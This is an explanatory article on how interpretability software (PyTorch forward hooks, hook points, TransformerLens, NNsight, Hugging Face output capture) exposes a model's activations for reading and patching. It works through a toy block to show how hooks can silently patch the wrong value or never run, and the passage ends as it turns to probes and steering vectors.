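# How interpretability tools represent a model's internal computation

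## What there is to represent inside a running model

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. Researchers examine the numbers the network computes between input and output, called *activations*, and change some of them to find out which ones matter. Activations differ from one input to the next, unlike the network's *weights*, which stay fixed once training ends.

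Researchers need software to access a model's activations, and that software has to present the network in some form, such as a list of parts or a list of arithmetic steps. The form determines which values a researcher can name, read or replace. Most of the tools work with PyTorch, a widely used Python library for building neural networks, and most of their users study transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models.

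### Inside a transformer layer

A transformer works on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. An embedding step turns each token into a vector, a stack of layers updates the vectors, and an unembedding step converts the final vectors into a score, or *logit*, for every token in the vocabulary. The highest scores go to the tokens the model predicts are most likely to come next.

The layers communicate through what Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the *residual stream*: a running vector at each token position. No layer overwrites this vector. Each one computes something from it and adds the result back in, so that at any depth the stream equals the original embedding plus the sum of everything the earlier layers have produced. In most current models a layer makes two such additions:

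```
x'  = x  + Attention(Norm(x))
x'' = x' + MLP(Norm(x'))
```

Norm stands for normalization, which keeps the numbers in a manageable range. The common version, layer normalization, subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then rescales and shifts each entry by learned amounts.

Attention moves information between positions using several *heads* that work in parallel. At every position j, a head computes a value vector v_j = W_V x_j from its input x_j. For each position i, it mixes these vectors into r_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j and multiplies the mixture by an output matrix W_O. The numbers A_ij, called the attention pattern, set how much position i draws on position j. In a language model, position i can draw only on itself and earlier positions. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) then applies a linear map, a simple nonlinear function and another linear map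 to each position separately. A classic choice of nonlinear function is ReLU, which sets negative entries to zero and leaves the others unchanged.

Ordinary attention code stacks the r vectors of all the heads and multiplies the stack by a single large output matrix, because one big product runs faster than many small ones. Elhage and colleagues show that the result equals a sum of separate contributions, W_O¹r¹ + W_O²r² + …, with one term per head. The efficient code never computes these terms individually, which causes trouble for people building tools to show what a particular head added to the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues expect such mismatches in general, because the form of a computation that people understand best will probably differ from the form that runs fastest.

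### Reading, intervening and patching

In most experiments on a network's internals, researchers insert their own code between the network's computational steps (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, *NNsight and NDIF*, 2024). The simplest such code reads an activation, copying it for study and letting the run continue unchanged. Code that replaces or alters the activation before the run continues performs an *intervention*.

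Reading a model's internal state without changing it gives correlational evidence, as Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues (2026) note in *MURANO* about their own framework for running such experiments. They reran part of a well-known study of GPT-2 small, an early language model. Each test sentence introduces two people, such as Mary and John, and stops where the model should name the one who receives a drink from the other. Three attention heads that the original study had singled out did attend to the right name, with average attention from the last token of 0.812, 0.742 and 0.460. Someone who read only the attention patterns would have concluded that the model depends on these heads. But when the team replaced the outputs of all three with an average value, the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one (the difference between the two logits) rose slightly, from 3.484 to 3.520,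 rather than falling. The experiment therefore gives no sign that the model needs those heads for its answer.

*Activation patching* is the intervention that matters most for comparing tools. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) defines it as overwriting some activations during a run with activations saved from a run on a different input, then observing the effect on the output. It is also called causal tracing, interchange intervention and resample ablation, among other names. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a browser tool for people outside the field, explains it with two prompts and three runs. In the first run, the source prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in" leads the model to "Paris". In the second, the target prompt "The Colosseum is in" leads it to "Rome". The third run repeats the target prompt, but the activation at one chosen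 layer and position comes from the first run. If the output shifts towards "Paris", that activation was enough to produce the source behaviour in the new context. If the output stays at "Rome", the relevant information was somewhere else.

That last inference can be wrong. The output also stays the same if the replacement never took effect because the software wrote the new value somewhere the rest of the model does not read from. Patching alone cannot distinguish the two cases, so the researcher has to know what the tool did, and that depends on how the tool represents the model.

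### Four descriptions of one computation

A block small enough to work through by hand will serve as the running example. Its PyTorch code is:

```python
class Block(nn.Module):
    def __init__(self):
        super().__init__()
        self.W1 = nn.Linear(2, 2, bias=False)  # rows (1, -1) and (0, 1)
        self.W2 = nn.Linear(2, 1, bias=False)  # row (3, 1)

    def forward(self, x):
        h = torch.relu(self.W1(x))
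        return self.W2(h) + h.sum()
```

The comments give the weights, which in a real model would come from training. For the input x = (1, 2), the linear map W1 gives (1·1 − 1·2, 0·1 + 1·2) = (−1, 2). ReLU turns this into h = (0, 2). W2 gives 3·0 + 1·2 = 2, the sum of h's entries is also 2, and the block returns 4.

The code above is the first description, the *Python source*. *PyTorch* (Paszke, Lerer and colleagues, 2019), the paper that introduced the library, stresses that a PyTorch model is just a Python program and can use loops, branches and anything else in the language. The source is complete, but it names only some of the values. It has a variable for h, for example, but no name for the vector (−1, 2), because the code passes that vector straight from W1 to ReLU.

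PyTorch also keeps a *tree of modules*. A module is a named building block, an object of the class nn.Module, that can contain other modules. Here the tree has a Block at the top with W1 and W2 beneath it. ReLU, the sum and the final addition are not in the tree because the code calls them as plain functions and operators.

The *graph of operations* does include them. An operation is a single computation on tensors, PyTorch's term for arrays of numbers, and the edges of the graph are the tensors that pass from one operation to the next. For the block it has five nodes: a matrix product, a ReLU, another matrix product, a sum and an addition. (A finer-grained graph might also list the transposing of a weight matrix. How finely to divide the work is partly a choice.)

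The last level is the *programs that run on the GPU*, the chip that does the arithmetic. Programmers call these programs kernels. *TensorFlow* (Abadi, Agarwal and colleagues, 2015), Google's account of its own machine-learning library, defines an operation as an abstract computation, such as "matrix multiply", and a kernel as a particular implementation of an operation for a particular type of device. In PyTorch, Python runs the loops and branches on the CPU and queues kernels for the GPU as it goes. The GPU receives one kernel after another, so little of the source code's structure survives at this level.

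Modules, operations and kernels do not correspond one to one. A module can contain any number of operations, and a whole transformer layer is usually one module. Even a plain linear layer with a bias term contains at least two operations, a matrix product and an addition, according to *Automatic Differentiation from Scratch* (2026).

Conversely, an operation may have no module of its own. Taylor and Kriegeskorte (2023), in *Extracting and visualizing hidden activations and computational graphs of PyTorch models*, point out that a programmer can write ReLU either as a module or as a function call. The arithmetic is the same, but a tool that reads module outputs can extract the result only from the module version. A coding choice that doesn't affect what the model computes may therefore determine whether a researcher can observe a step.

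The first code listing in the PyTorch paper defines a small image classifier with two modules, a convolution and a linear layer, and calls ReLU as a function between them. The code stores the ReLU's result in t2, but the next line passes the linear layer t1, the value from before the ReLU, so the ReLU has no effect on the output. This is presumably a slip, and a harmless one in a listing meant to show style. The tree of modules is the same with or without the slip, but a graph of the listing's operations would show that nothing uses the ReLU's result.

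Kernels also don't always match the operations in the code one to one. Without compilation, the GPU runs one kernel for each operation, writing every intermediate result to memory and reading it back (PyTorch, 2026). The compiler saves time by merging dependent operations into a single kernel, in a step called fusion. PyTorch's tuning guide gives the example of GELU, a smoother relative of ReLU, which it writes as x · 0.5 · (1 + erf(x / 1.41421)). After fusion, one kernel loads x, performs all five elementary operations and stores only the result.

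The table lists every value in the running example under each description. The last column covers the case where a compiler has fused everything after the first matrix product, which is one of several possibilities.

| Value | Python source | Tree of modules | Graph of operations | GPU, one kernel per operation | GPU, after fusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | x | input of Block and of W1 | graph input | in memory | in memory |
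| (−1, 2) | no name | output of W1 | first matrix product | in memory | in memory |
| (0, 2) | h | input of W2, output of no module | ReLU | in memory | never stored |
| 2 | no name | output of W2 | second matrix product | in memory | never stored |
| 2 | no name | absent | sum | in memory | never stored |
| 4 | return value | output of Block | addition | in memory | in memory |

With the tree of modules alone, a researcher can read h, because h is the input to W2, but can't patch it correctly there. For a second input, (3, 1), h is (2, 1) and the block returns 7 + 3 = 10. If the researcher inserts this h into the run on (1, 2), the output should also be 10, because everything after h depends only on h. But replacing h at the input to W2 changes only what W2 receives. The sum still uses the old h, so the block returns 7 + 2 = 9, a plausible number, without raising an error.

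A tool could give the researcher any of these descriptions, but each has drawbacks. The source code leaves nothing out, but using it directly means editing every model's code by hand, which Taylor and Kriegeskorte call time-consuming and error-prone. It also covers every branch that *could* run, without recording which one did. The tree of modules has names chosen by the model's author and is available in any PyTorch model built from modules, but it has the problems of the missing sum and the half-patched h. A graph of operations includes both the sum and h, but somebody must first extract it from the program, and a flat list of matrix products and additions may no longer show which of them belong to layer 12's attention. The kernels are what the hardware executes, but after fusion they are the description most likely to lack the values a researcher wants.

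Labels can mislead readers about which description a tool offers. NNsight, a library for interventions, is formally defined in terms of a "computation graph", but Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues specify that the graph's operation nodes correspond to PyTorch modules, so it has no separate node for the sum in the running example.

### From named graph nodes to hooks

Researchers once got the graph of operations by default. Early versions of TensorFlow required a programmer to build the whole graph, called a static graph, before running it. Every node had a name, and Abadi and colleagues describe a built-in Run call that needed only a node's name and output number to retrieve the data flowing along any edge of the graph or replace it with other data. They report that Inception, an image-recognition network, had 36,000 operations in this form.

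Google Research's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* announced the release of Lucid, a library for visualizing neural networks. Lucid produces images that strongly activate a chosen part of a vision model. Its tutorial loads a saved graph and selects the target with the string "mixed4a_pre_relu:476", which means channel 476 of the node mixed4a_pre_relu. The name suggests that the node's values come just before a ReLU, in the middle of what a programmer would think of as one layer.

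Static graphs were unpleasant to program with, however. Reed, DeVito and colleagues (2022), in *torch.fx*, recall that users had to leave Python for what amounted to a separate language, where Python's usual debugging tools did not work. PyTorch instead adopted *eager execution*, in which each operation runs as soon as Python reaches it. Paszke and colleagues listed as one advantage that users could print or inspect intermediate results as in any other program. TensorFlow's second major version also runs eagerly by default, as *A Comparative Survey of PyTorch vs TensorFlow for Deep Learning* (2025) recounts. With eager execution, researchers lost the ready-made graph, which had a name for every operation. A programmer can print an intermediate value from inside the model's own code, but somebody studying another person's model needs to reach that value from outside the code, and the modules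 were the named parts that remained for doing so.

The change is visible in Lucent, which brought Lucid's methods to PyTorch. Its guide uses "inception4a:476", the output of an entire module, and Lucent finds the available names by walking through nested modules, as in "inception3a->branch1->conv". A value just before a ReLU can be named only if a module boundary falls there.

Researchers used forward hooks to read or replace values at those boundaries. A forward hook is a function that the researcher writes and PyTorch runs whenever the model calls a given module. Hooks in a notebook were already a usual way to reach a small model's activations by the end of 2021, when the AI company Anthropic described its internal tool in *Garcon* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

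## Runtime hooks on modules

To use a forward hook, a researcher picks a module from the tree, registers a function on it and runs the model as usual, without editing the model's code. This is possible because PyTorch supplies the method that runs the module, `__call__`. The model's author writes a method called `forward`, but anyone using the module writes `block(x)`, which Python turns into a call to `__call__`. That method runs `forward` and any hooks registered to run before or after it. *PyTorch hooks Part 2*, a guide on the library's developer forum, explains that hooks work only when the module is run through `__call__`.

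### From the call to the returned value

Suppose the running example has reached `self.W2(h)`. A reply in the forum thread *`register_forward_hook` doesn't work for NestedTensor* reproduces the source code of `__call__`, which goes through these steps:

1. PyTorch looks for hooks. If there are none, it runs `forward` at once and skips the rest.
2. It passes the module and a tuple of inputs to each *pre-hook*. If a pre-hook returns a value, that value replaces the input, both for `forward` and for any pre-hooks still to run.
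3. It runs `forward` on the resulting input.
4. It passes the module, the input and the output to each *forward hook*. A returned value replaces the output in the same way.
5. It hands the final output back to the code that called the module.

A hook that only reads should return None, Python's empty value, which PyTorch treats as "no change". A Python function without a return statement also returns None. A hook whose only line is `output = output * 0` therefore has no effect, because it doesn't return the new tensor.

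The opposite mistake is to return something by accident. The hook `lambda m, i, o: cache.setdefault("W1", o)` is meant to save an output, but it also returns whatever the dictionary holds under that name. On the first run, that is the current output, so nothing changes. On the second run, the hook returns the first run's output, and PyTorch replaces the new output with it. Mistakes like these are *silent failures*. They raise no exception, and the researcher gets a plausible but wrong value or an intervention that changes nothing.

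A hook stays active until the researcher removes it with the handle that PyTorch returns at registration. If the researcher reruns a notebook cell without removing the hook it registered, PyTorch registers a second copy, and a hook that adds a vector to the residual stream then adds it twice. PyTorch also offers global hooks, which run on every module in the program before that module's own hooks. The documentation page *torch.nn.modules.module.register_module_forward_hook* recommends global hooks only for debugging and profiling.

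*Backward hooks* work on gradients, the derivatives that PyTorch computes by going backwards from an output. Researchers use gradients to estimate how sensitive the output is to an internal value. A full backward hook receives the gradients for a module's inputs and outputs, and can return a replacement for the input gradients. To capture these gradients, PyTorch passes the inputs and outputs through an extra step that doesn't change their values but adds an entry to the record it keeps for differentiation. An older kind of backward hook, now deprecated, didn't use this step and was attached to the operation that produced the module's output. According to *PyTorch hooks Part 2*, it worked for modules made of a single recorded operation but failed for others, such as linear layers.

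### Changing h for one consumer or for all of them

No hook receives the running example's ReLU as such, though a forward hook on W1 can read the value just before it and a pre-hook on W2 the value just after. Now suppose a researcher wants to know what the block would return if h were (5, 2):

```python
def set_h(module, args):
    return (torch.tensor([5.0, 2.0]),)

handle = block.W2.register_forward_pre_hook(set_h)
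block(torch.tensor([1.0, 2.0]))    # returns 19
handle.remove()
```

W2 now gives 3·5 + 1·2 = 17, but the sum still uses the old h and adds 2, for a total of 19. If h had changed everywhere, the sum would have added 7 and the block would have returned 24. Like the patch in the previous section, the pre-hook changed h for only one of the two operations that use it.

Other ways of making the change give other answers:

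| Hook | W2 uses | The sum uses | Block returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 2) | (0, 2) | 4 |
| Pre-hook on W2 returns a new tensor | (5, 2) | (0, 2) | 19 |
| Pre-hook on W2 overwrites h in place | (5, 2) | (5, 2) | 24 |
| Forward hook on W2 overwrites h in place | (0, 2) | (5, 2) | 9 |
| Forward hook on W1 returns (5, 2) | (5, 2) | (5, 2) | 24 |

Overwriting a tensor in place changes the numbers inside it, so any code holding that tensor gets the new ones. With the pre-hook that does this, the forward pass returns 24 only because Python evaluates `self.W2(h) + h.sum()` from left to right, which means the hook changes `h` before the sum is computed. If the sum came first in the expression, the result would be 19 again.

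The 9 comes from a forward hook, which runs after W2 has used the old h. An older version of PyTorch's *torch.nn.modules.module.register_module_forward_hook* stated that changing the input at this stage has no effect on `forward`. That is true of W2's own `forward`, but the surrounding block's `forward` is still running and uses h later.

The hook on W1 is the most dependable of these. It works because ReLU leaves (5, 2) unchanged and because only the ReLU uses W1's output. In activation patching, a researcher can also patch at the output of the module before other nonlinear functions, by inserting the value the other run had before the function. For the second input from the previous section, (3, 1), W1 gives (2, 1). Inserting that at W1's output in the run on (1, 2) returns the correct 10, whereas the patch at W2's input returned 9.

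Gradients have the same problem. A full backward hook on W2 reports a gradient of (3, 1) for its input, which covers only the path through W2. The block's sensitivity to h is (4, 2), because the sum contributes another (1, 1).

In a transformer, the residual stream halfway through a layer is a value with two consumers. PyTorch's *transformer.py*, the source file for the library's built-in transformer layers, computes the "norm first" version of a layer in two lines, which without their mask arguments read:

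```python
x = x + self._sa_block(self.norm1(x))
x = x + self._ff_block(self.norm2(x))
```

These lines are the attention and MLP additions from the previous section. No module outputs the value x has between them. A pre-hook on `norm2` reads that value correctly, but a replacement made there reaches only the MLP, because the addition on the same line still carries the old x forward to every later layer. A researcher who patched this way would measure the effect through one MLP and could easily report it as the effect of the whole stream. One way to replace x for the later layers too is to save x at the input to `norm1` and then hook `dropout1`, whose output the first line adds to x. If that hook returns the desired stream minus the saved x, the addition produces the desired stream, up to rounding.

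### The product inside a gated MLP

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) is a method for changing a fact that a language model has stored, such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands. It does so by editing the last weight matrix of one MLP, and to calculate the edit it needs the vector which that matrix multiplies. In Llama, a widely studied family of language models, the MLP is *gated*. It applies two linear maps to the same input, passes one result through a nonlinear function and multiplies the two entry by entry:

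```python
down_proj(act_fn(gate_proj(x)) * up_proj(x))
```

ROME needs the product, which no module outputs because a bare `*` computes it. A researcher can still get it because the next step, `down_proj`, is a module, and a pre-hook on `down_proj` receives the product as its input. Replacing the product there is also correct, since nothing else uses it.

Both conveniences happen to follow from how the programmer wrote the code. If the programmer had applied `down_proj`'s weights through a function call, no hook would reach the product. If another step had also used the product, the researcher would have needed a hook on every step that used it, and each of those steps would have had to be a module. An experiment only slightly different from ROME may need a value that no module takes as input or returns as output. PyTorch's own encoder layer calls ReLU as a function by default, but it also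 happens to pass the result to a dropout module, where a pre-hook can access it.

According to the documentation of graphpatch, a library for activation patching, hooks work on existing models without changes to their code, but they give access only to the inputs and outputs of modules. To reach values computed inside a module, a researcher relying on hooks has to rewrite the model by hand.

### Calls that bypass the hook

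A module in the tree may also run without triggering its hooks. The simplest cause is code that calls `forward` directly. If the running example used `self.W1.forward(x)` instead of `self.W1(x)`, the block would return the same numbers, but Python would not run W1's `__call__` method, so a hook on W1 would do nothing.

A parent module can also use a submodule's weights without calling the submodule, in which case the submodule's forward hooks don't run. PyTorch's standard attention module, `nn.MultiheadAttention`, does this with its output projection, `out_proj`. In the forum thread *Pytorch Transformer doesn't work with register_forward_pre_hook*, a user put the same pre-hook on `out_proj` and on an ordinary linear layer, and only the linear layer's hook printed anything. The reply explained that the attention module never calls `out_proj` and only passes its parameters to a function that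 computes all of attention. Source code quoted in another thread, *Using hook to get the gradient of attention map in nn.MultiheadAttention*, shows that the faster inference route similarly passes `out_proj.weight` and `out_proj.bias` to a built-in function.

This matters to anyone who wants to separate the contributions of attention heads. The input to the output projection is the stack of vectors from all the heads. A researcher can multiply each head's vector by that head's slice of the output matrix to recover the separate terms, which the efficient code never computes. A pre-hook on `out_proj` is the natural place to get the stack, but here it never runs. The user in the first thread asked for a systematic way to detect submodules that the model never calls. The person who replied knew of none beyond attaching hooks and looking at what they print, which the user had already done.

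Whole layers can do the same. `nn.TransformerEncoderLayer` has a *fast path* that passes the weights of its attention, normalization and linear modules to a single built-in function and calls none of those modules. PyTorch's *TransformerEncoderLayer* lists the conditions for taking this path, including that the model is in evaluation mode and that PyTorch is not tracking gradients. Interpretability researchers often run models this way. In the thread that reproduces the source of `__call__`, a user wanted attention weights from the last encoder layer, but the dictionary that the hook was meant to fill stayed empty, and the user took almost six hours to find the cause. The hook worked when the user left out either evaluation mode or the instruction to switch off gradients.

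PyTorch has since changed the layer so that, in version 2.6.0, it takes the ordinary path if it or any module inside it has a forward hook or pre-hook. Hooks inside the layer now run in cases where they used to be skipped, but attaching one changes which code computes the answer. The two paths implement the same mathematics, though their results may differ by small rounding errors. The documentation's list of conditions does not mention hooks, so a user who measures the layer's speed with a hook attached could be timing the slower, ordinary path without knowing it. The check also covers only hooks registered on individual modules. PyTorch keeps global hooks in a separate list, so, judging from the code, a global hook alone would leave the fast path on and would not run on anything inside the layer.

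### Hooks that run and still mislead

PyTorch runs a forward hook each time the module's `forward` method computes an output, sometimes more than once per run. If a model uses the same `nn.ReLU` module in two places, a hook that saves the output under the module's name keeps only the second value, and a hook that changes the output changes it in both places. Text generation also triggers the hook repeatedly, because the model runs again for each new token. After twenty tokens, a dictionary entry called "layer 12" holds only the activations from the last step, and an intervention meant for the prompt has also been applied at every later step. Saving outputs to a list keeps all of them, and counting the calls lets a hook intervene only on the intended ones.

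Pre-hooks can also miss arguments. A Python function can receive arguments by position, as in `W2(h)`, or by keyword, as in `W2(input=h)`. According to PyTorch's *torch.nn.modules.module.register_module_forward_pre_hook*, the hook receives only positional arguments, while keyword arguments go straight to `forward`. Hooks on individual modules behave the same way by default, so a pre-hook on W2 gets an empty tuple when the call is `W2(input=h)`. If the hook reads the first item, Python raises an error, but if it loops over the tuple to double every tensor, it does nothing and the run continues unchanged.

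Transformer code often passes both positional and keyword arguments in the same call. The example model in Hugging Face's *Tracing model intermediate outputs* runs each layer as `layer(hidden_states, **kwargs)`, where `**kwargs` stands for any number of keyword arguments. By default, a pre-hook on the layer receives only the hidden states. PyTorch's *Allow Module forward-pre and forward hooks to take kwargs* added an option, `with_kwargs`, that also passes keyword arguments to hooks on individual modules when the researcher turns it on.

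A hook can also record the right value and lose it afterwards. What it saves is normally the same tensor that the model goes on using. Suppose the running example had been written like this:

```python
h = self.W1(x)
h.relu_()
```

The underscore in `relu_` means that the operation overwrites its input. A forward hook on W1 saves (−1, 2), but `relu_` then changes the saved tensor to (0, 2), so a reader would wrongly conclude that W1 produced no negative number. Calling `detach()`, a common way to remove a saved tensor from gradient tracking, doesn't prevent this because the result shares the original's memory. Calling `clone()` in the hook does, because it copies the data. If a module has a backward hook, PyTorch raises an error when code modifies the module's inputs or outputs in place, but it has no such check for forward hooks.

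Even when a hook runs, it may not capture each head's attention weights. By default, PyTorch's `MultiheadAttention` returns the weights averaged over all heads. The average is a well-formed attention pattern, but it may not match that of any individual head. The problem is easier to spot inside `nn.TransformerEncoderLayer`, which calls its attention module with weight output turned off, so a hook on that module receives `None` in place of the weights.

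### The case for hooks

Poupart (2025) notes in *TDHook* that most existing interpretability frameworks are built on PyTorch's hooks. The main reason is that a hook can be attached to any PyTorch module, so researchers can study a new architecture before a tool's developers add support for it. Poupart's library, also called TDHook, uses hooks to cover models that language-model tools are often poorly suited to, such as image captioners and reinforcement-learning agents made of several networks. It requires only PyTorch and one other package. Poupart also found that TransformerLens, a library that converts each model to a common format, uses extra memory for the conversion. Hooks work on the original model, which avoids both this extra memory use and the risk of conversion errors.

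Few methods work better than hooks for accessing the output of a whole layer, or of an MLP that is its own module. The value has a name and the model's code stays unchanged, although running the model through a compiler or a specialized inference engine can make hooks harder to use.

In 2026, Hugging Face adopted forward hooks to capture outputs in its Transformers library, which supplies many of the open models that researchers study. Users can ask a model to return its *hidden states* (the residual stream as it leaves each layer) and its attention weights. The library had been collecting these by *monkey-patching*, which means replacing a method on an existing object while the program runs. For each request, it went through all the modules, replaced the `forward` methods it needed with versions that recorded their outputs, and restored the originals afterwards.

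Cyrilvallez (2026), in *[core] Faster and thread-safe check_model_inputs implementation*, proposed hooks as the replacement, mainly for thread safety. A simple web server may run one model in several threads at once, and under the old scheme each thread patched the same methods. In a test with two threads running Llama 3.1 8B, memory use grew without limit, and Cyrilvallez describes the collected hidden states as fully random. With hooks, memory stayed stable and the hidden states were correct.

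The other reason was overhead. The new code goes through the modules once, the first time a user asks for internal outputs, and installs hooks that do nothing unless a call requests those outputs. Arthur Zucker, who reviewed the proposal, had wanted no hooks on models whose users never ask for these outputs, partly because hooks make error traces harder to read. On a small input to the same Llama model, the new code shortened a run without capture from 33.7 to 33.3 milliseconds and a run with capture from 35.3 to 34.1. These savings are small, but they show that hooks need not slow a model noticeably. Each thread stores the outputs it collects in its own variable. PyTorch's compiler cannot trace reads of that kind of variable, so compiled models use a shared one instead and are still not thread-safe when capturing outputs.

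The project merged the change on 6 February 2026 and listed it in the release notes for Transformers 5.2.0. The maintainers did not backport it to version 4, so users still on that version do not have the fix.

The new system can also miss outputs, because Hugging Face attaches these hooks according to a list that gives the exact class of module to record for each kind of output. If someone swaps in a different class, such as one with a custom attention kernel, the list still points to the old class and the hooks never run. The library automatically updates the list from a register of replacements when a user loads a model with `from_pretrained`, but a researcher who builds the model directly has to call `patch_output_recorders` by hand.

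## Hook points written into the model, and adapters around it

A forward hook needs a module to attach to. If no module outputs the value a researcher wants, somebody can add one that does. A *hook point* is a module that returns its input unchanged and exists only so that a hook has a place to run. In the running example, a hook point gives h a site of its own:

```python
h = self.hook_h(torch.relu(self.W1(x)))
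return self.W2(h) + h.sum()
```

For the input (1, 2) the block still returns 4. If a hook on `hook_h` returns (5, 2), both W2 and the sum use the new value and the block returns 24, whereas the pre-hook on W2 gave 19. To affect both, the hook point has to come before `h` is passed to either one. With `self.W2(self.hook_h(h)) + h.sum()`, only W2 would use the new value, and the block would return 19 again.

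The drawback is that somebody has to edit the model's code.

### Garcon and TransformerLens

Anthropic trained its own models, so its researchers could put hook points wherever they wanted. Elhage and colleagues called these "probe points" in Garcon and gave each a name, such as `layers.4.mlp.post_activation`. A researcher could attach a function to a probe point to read or replace the tensor there, much as with a PyTorch hook.

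Garcon was built for models too large for one computer. The researcher's notebook sent a function to a server, which ran it next to the model, so the function could reduce the data before the server sent it back. For example, Anthropic's team ran up to millions of text samples through a model and kept only each neuron's ten strongest activations. Sending back every activation would have been orders of magnitude slower. By December 2021, Anthropic used Garcon for essentially all of its interpretability work. Outsiders could not simply copy it because the implementation depended heavily on Anthropic's model code and infrastructure.

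Neel Nanda, one of Garcon's authors, wrote TransformerLens after leaving the company, out of frustration with the public tools for studying a model's internals. The TransformerLens project page credits Garcon's interface as the inspiration for its core features. Since Nanda could not add hook points to other people's models, he wrote a transformer of his own, HookedTransformer, and had the library load published weights into it. TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformer.py* (2026) reproduces the source code, in which hook points look much like `hook_h` above:

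```python
embed = self.hook_embed(self.embed(tokens))
```

These are ordinary PyTorch hooks underneath. TransformerLens' *The Hook System* lists two additions: every site has a string name, such as `blocks.5.hook_resid_post` for the residual stream after block 5, and the library can remove hooks automatically after a run. Rerunning a notebook cell can add the same hook twice, and automatic removal prevents this only if the researcher uses the functions that provide it.

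### Sites inside attention and the MLP

The formula in the first section left out some steps of attention. Each head computes a *query* vector at position i and a *key* vector at position j and takes their dot product to get a score. A function called softmax then turns the scores for position i into positive numbers that sum to 1, the attention pattern A_ij. In many models these steps happen inside a single module or function.

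The table gives HookedTransformer's names for sites in block 5 and compares them with what module hooks can usually do on the original model.

| Value | Name after `blocks.5.` | Module hooks on the original |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream between attention and MLP | `hook_resid_mid` | Can read it, but cannot replace it for all later steps at one site |
| Queries, keys, values, split by head | `attn.hook_q`, `hook_k`, `hook_v` | In GPT-2, one joined vector holds all three |
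| Separate inputs for queries, keys, values | `hook_q_input`, `hook_k_input`, `hook_v_input` | One shared tensor |
| Scores before softmax | `attn.hook_attn_scores` | No module |
| Attention pattern | `attn.hook_pattern` | At best an output, returned after the model has used it |
| Each head's mixture r | `attn.hook_z` | One stack, if the model calls its output projection |
| Each head's term W_O r | `attn.hook_result` | The model never computes it |
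| MLP before its nonlinear function | `mlp.hook_pre` | Depends on how the author divided the code |
| Input to the MLP's last matrix | `mlp.hook_post` | Available if that matrix is a called module |

In a gated MLP, the last site holds the product that ROME uses. The separate query, key and value inputs each get their own copy of the residual stream, so a researcher can, for example, change the queries without changing the keys or values. This separation is deliberate, whereas the pre-hook on W2 produced it by accident.

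Some sites are off by default to save work. For example, computing every head's term separately at `hook_result` can quickly fill a GPU's memory. If a researcher adds a hook there without switching the site on, HookedTransformer raises an error that names the missing setting, whereas a hook on PyTorch's `out_proj`, which was never called, produced no message.

### The copy and the original

HookedTransformer lets a researcher write an analysis once and run it on many models, but somebody has to express each new architecture in the standard form, including every detail that differs from the others. For example, Gemma, Google's family of open models, multiplies its embeddings by a constant, and some Gemma versions also limit how large the logits can grow. A copy without the multiplication would still run and produce text-like output, but its numbers would be slightly or badly wrong.

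A comment on *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning for an hour* describes how to reproduce the post's model, a GPT-2 without working normalization, in TransformerLens by setting epsilon to 10¹². Epsilon is normally a tiny number that layer normalization adds to the variance before taking the square root, so that it never divides by zero. At 10¹², epsilon makes the variance negligible, so the layer divides every input by about a million and normalizes nothing. The value has to be set by hand because TransformerLens overwrites epsilon on loading. Without that step, the normalization layers would be active again without raising an error.

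Dumas (2025) writes in *nnterp* that custom implementations give consistent names but need manual work for each architecture and can differ numerically from the original model. Dumas's own library instead renames the original model's modules.

### Folded and centred weights

By default, HookedTransformer also rewrites the weights into a form that is easier to interpret and should give the same predictions. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.HookedTransformer* gives the formulas.

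The main step is *folding* the normalization weights. The last steps of layer normalization, after centring and dividing, are the learned scale w and shift b. The next linear layer then multiplies by its weights W. Two multiplications in a row can become one, so TransformerLens multiplies the scale into W and leaves only the centring and dividing in the normalization layer. For one entry with a scale of 2, no shift and a next weight of 3:

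| | Original weights | Folded weights |
|---|---|---|
| After centring and dividing | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Learned scale | × 2 | none |
| Activation at the normalization output | 3 | 1.5 |
| Next weight | × 3 | × 6 |
| Output | 9 | 9 |

Both models produce the same output, but a researcher who reads the normalization layer's output gets 3 in one model and 1.5 in the other. With a shift of 1, the readings would be 4 and 1.5, because in the second model the shift is part of the next layer's bias, where it becomes 1 · 3 = 3. Both models would then output 12.

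In *centring*, TransformerLens removes the mean from the weights that write to the residual stream. This doesn't change what the model computes if it uses layer normalization, which subtracts the stream's mean before any component reads it. For example, if an MLP adds (5, 1) to an empty stream, the next normalization layer subtracts the mean, 3, to get (2, −2). After centring, the MLP adds (2, −2) directly. Llama and many other recent models use RMS normalization, which divides by the root mean square without subtracting the mean. Centring would change what these models compute, so only the scale can be folded.

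TransformerLens also centres the unembedding, so logits of (5, 3, 1) become (2, 0, −2). The softmax probabilities and the differences between logits stay the same, but a researcher who reports the raw logit of one token gets a different number.

In the last default step, TransformerLens moves the bias in each head's value vectors into the output bias of the whole layer. It can do this because a head's attention weights sum to 1, so a bias of 4 adds exactly 4 to the head's mixture of value vectors, whatever the attention pattern. The move doesn't change the result of an ordinary run, but it may change the result of an intervention. Suppose the head's output weight is 1 and a researcher sets the head's mixture to zero to see what the model does without it. With the original weights, the layer loses the 4 along with everything else from that head. With the processed weights, it keeps the 4,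 which is now in the layer's output bias. Replacing the mixture with its average over many prompts avoids this problem, because the average in the original model includes the bias.

Researchers often estimate how a component affects a logit by comparing what it writes to the residual stream with the unembedding weights. Raw unembedding weights leave out the scaling in the final normalization layer. If that layer multiplies a normalized entry by 2 and the unembedding weight is 3, each unit of the normalized entry adds 6 to the logit, but the raw unembedding shows only 3. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.bridge module* includes a warning that these comparisons are misleading unless the user has folded the normalization weights.

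### Moving a probe or a steering vector

A *probe* is a small classifier trained on a model's activations, for instance to detect whether a statement is true. A *steering vector* is a vector that researchers add to an activation to push the model towards some behaviour. Both are lists of numbers, so they are easy to save from one tool and load into another.

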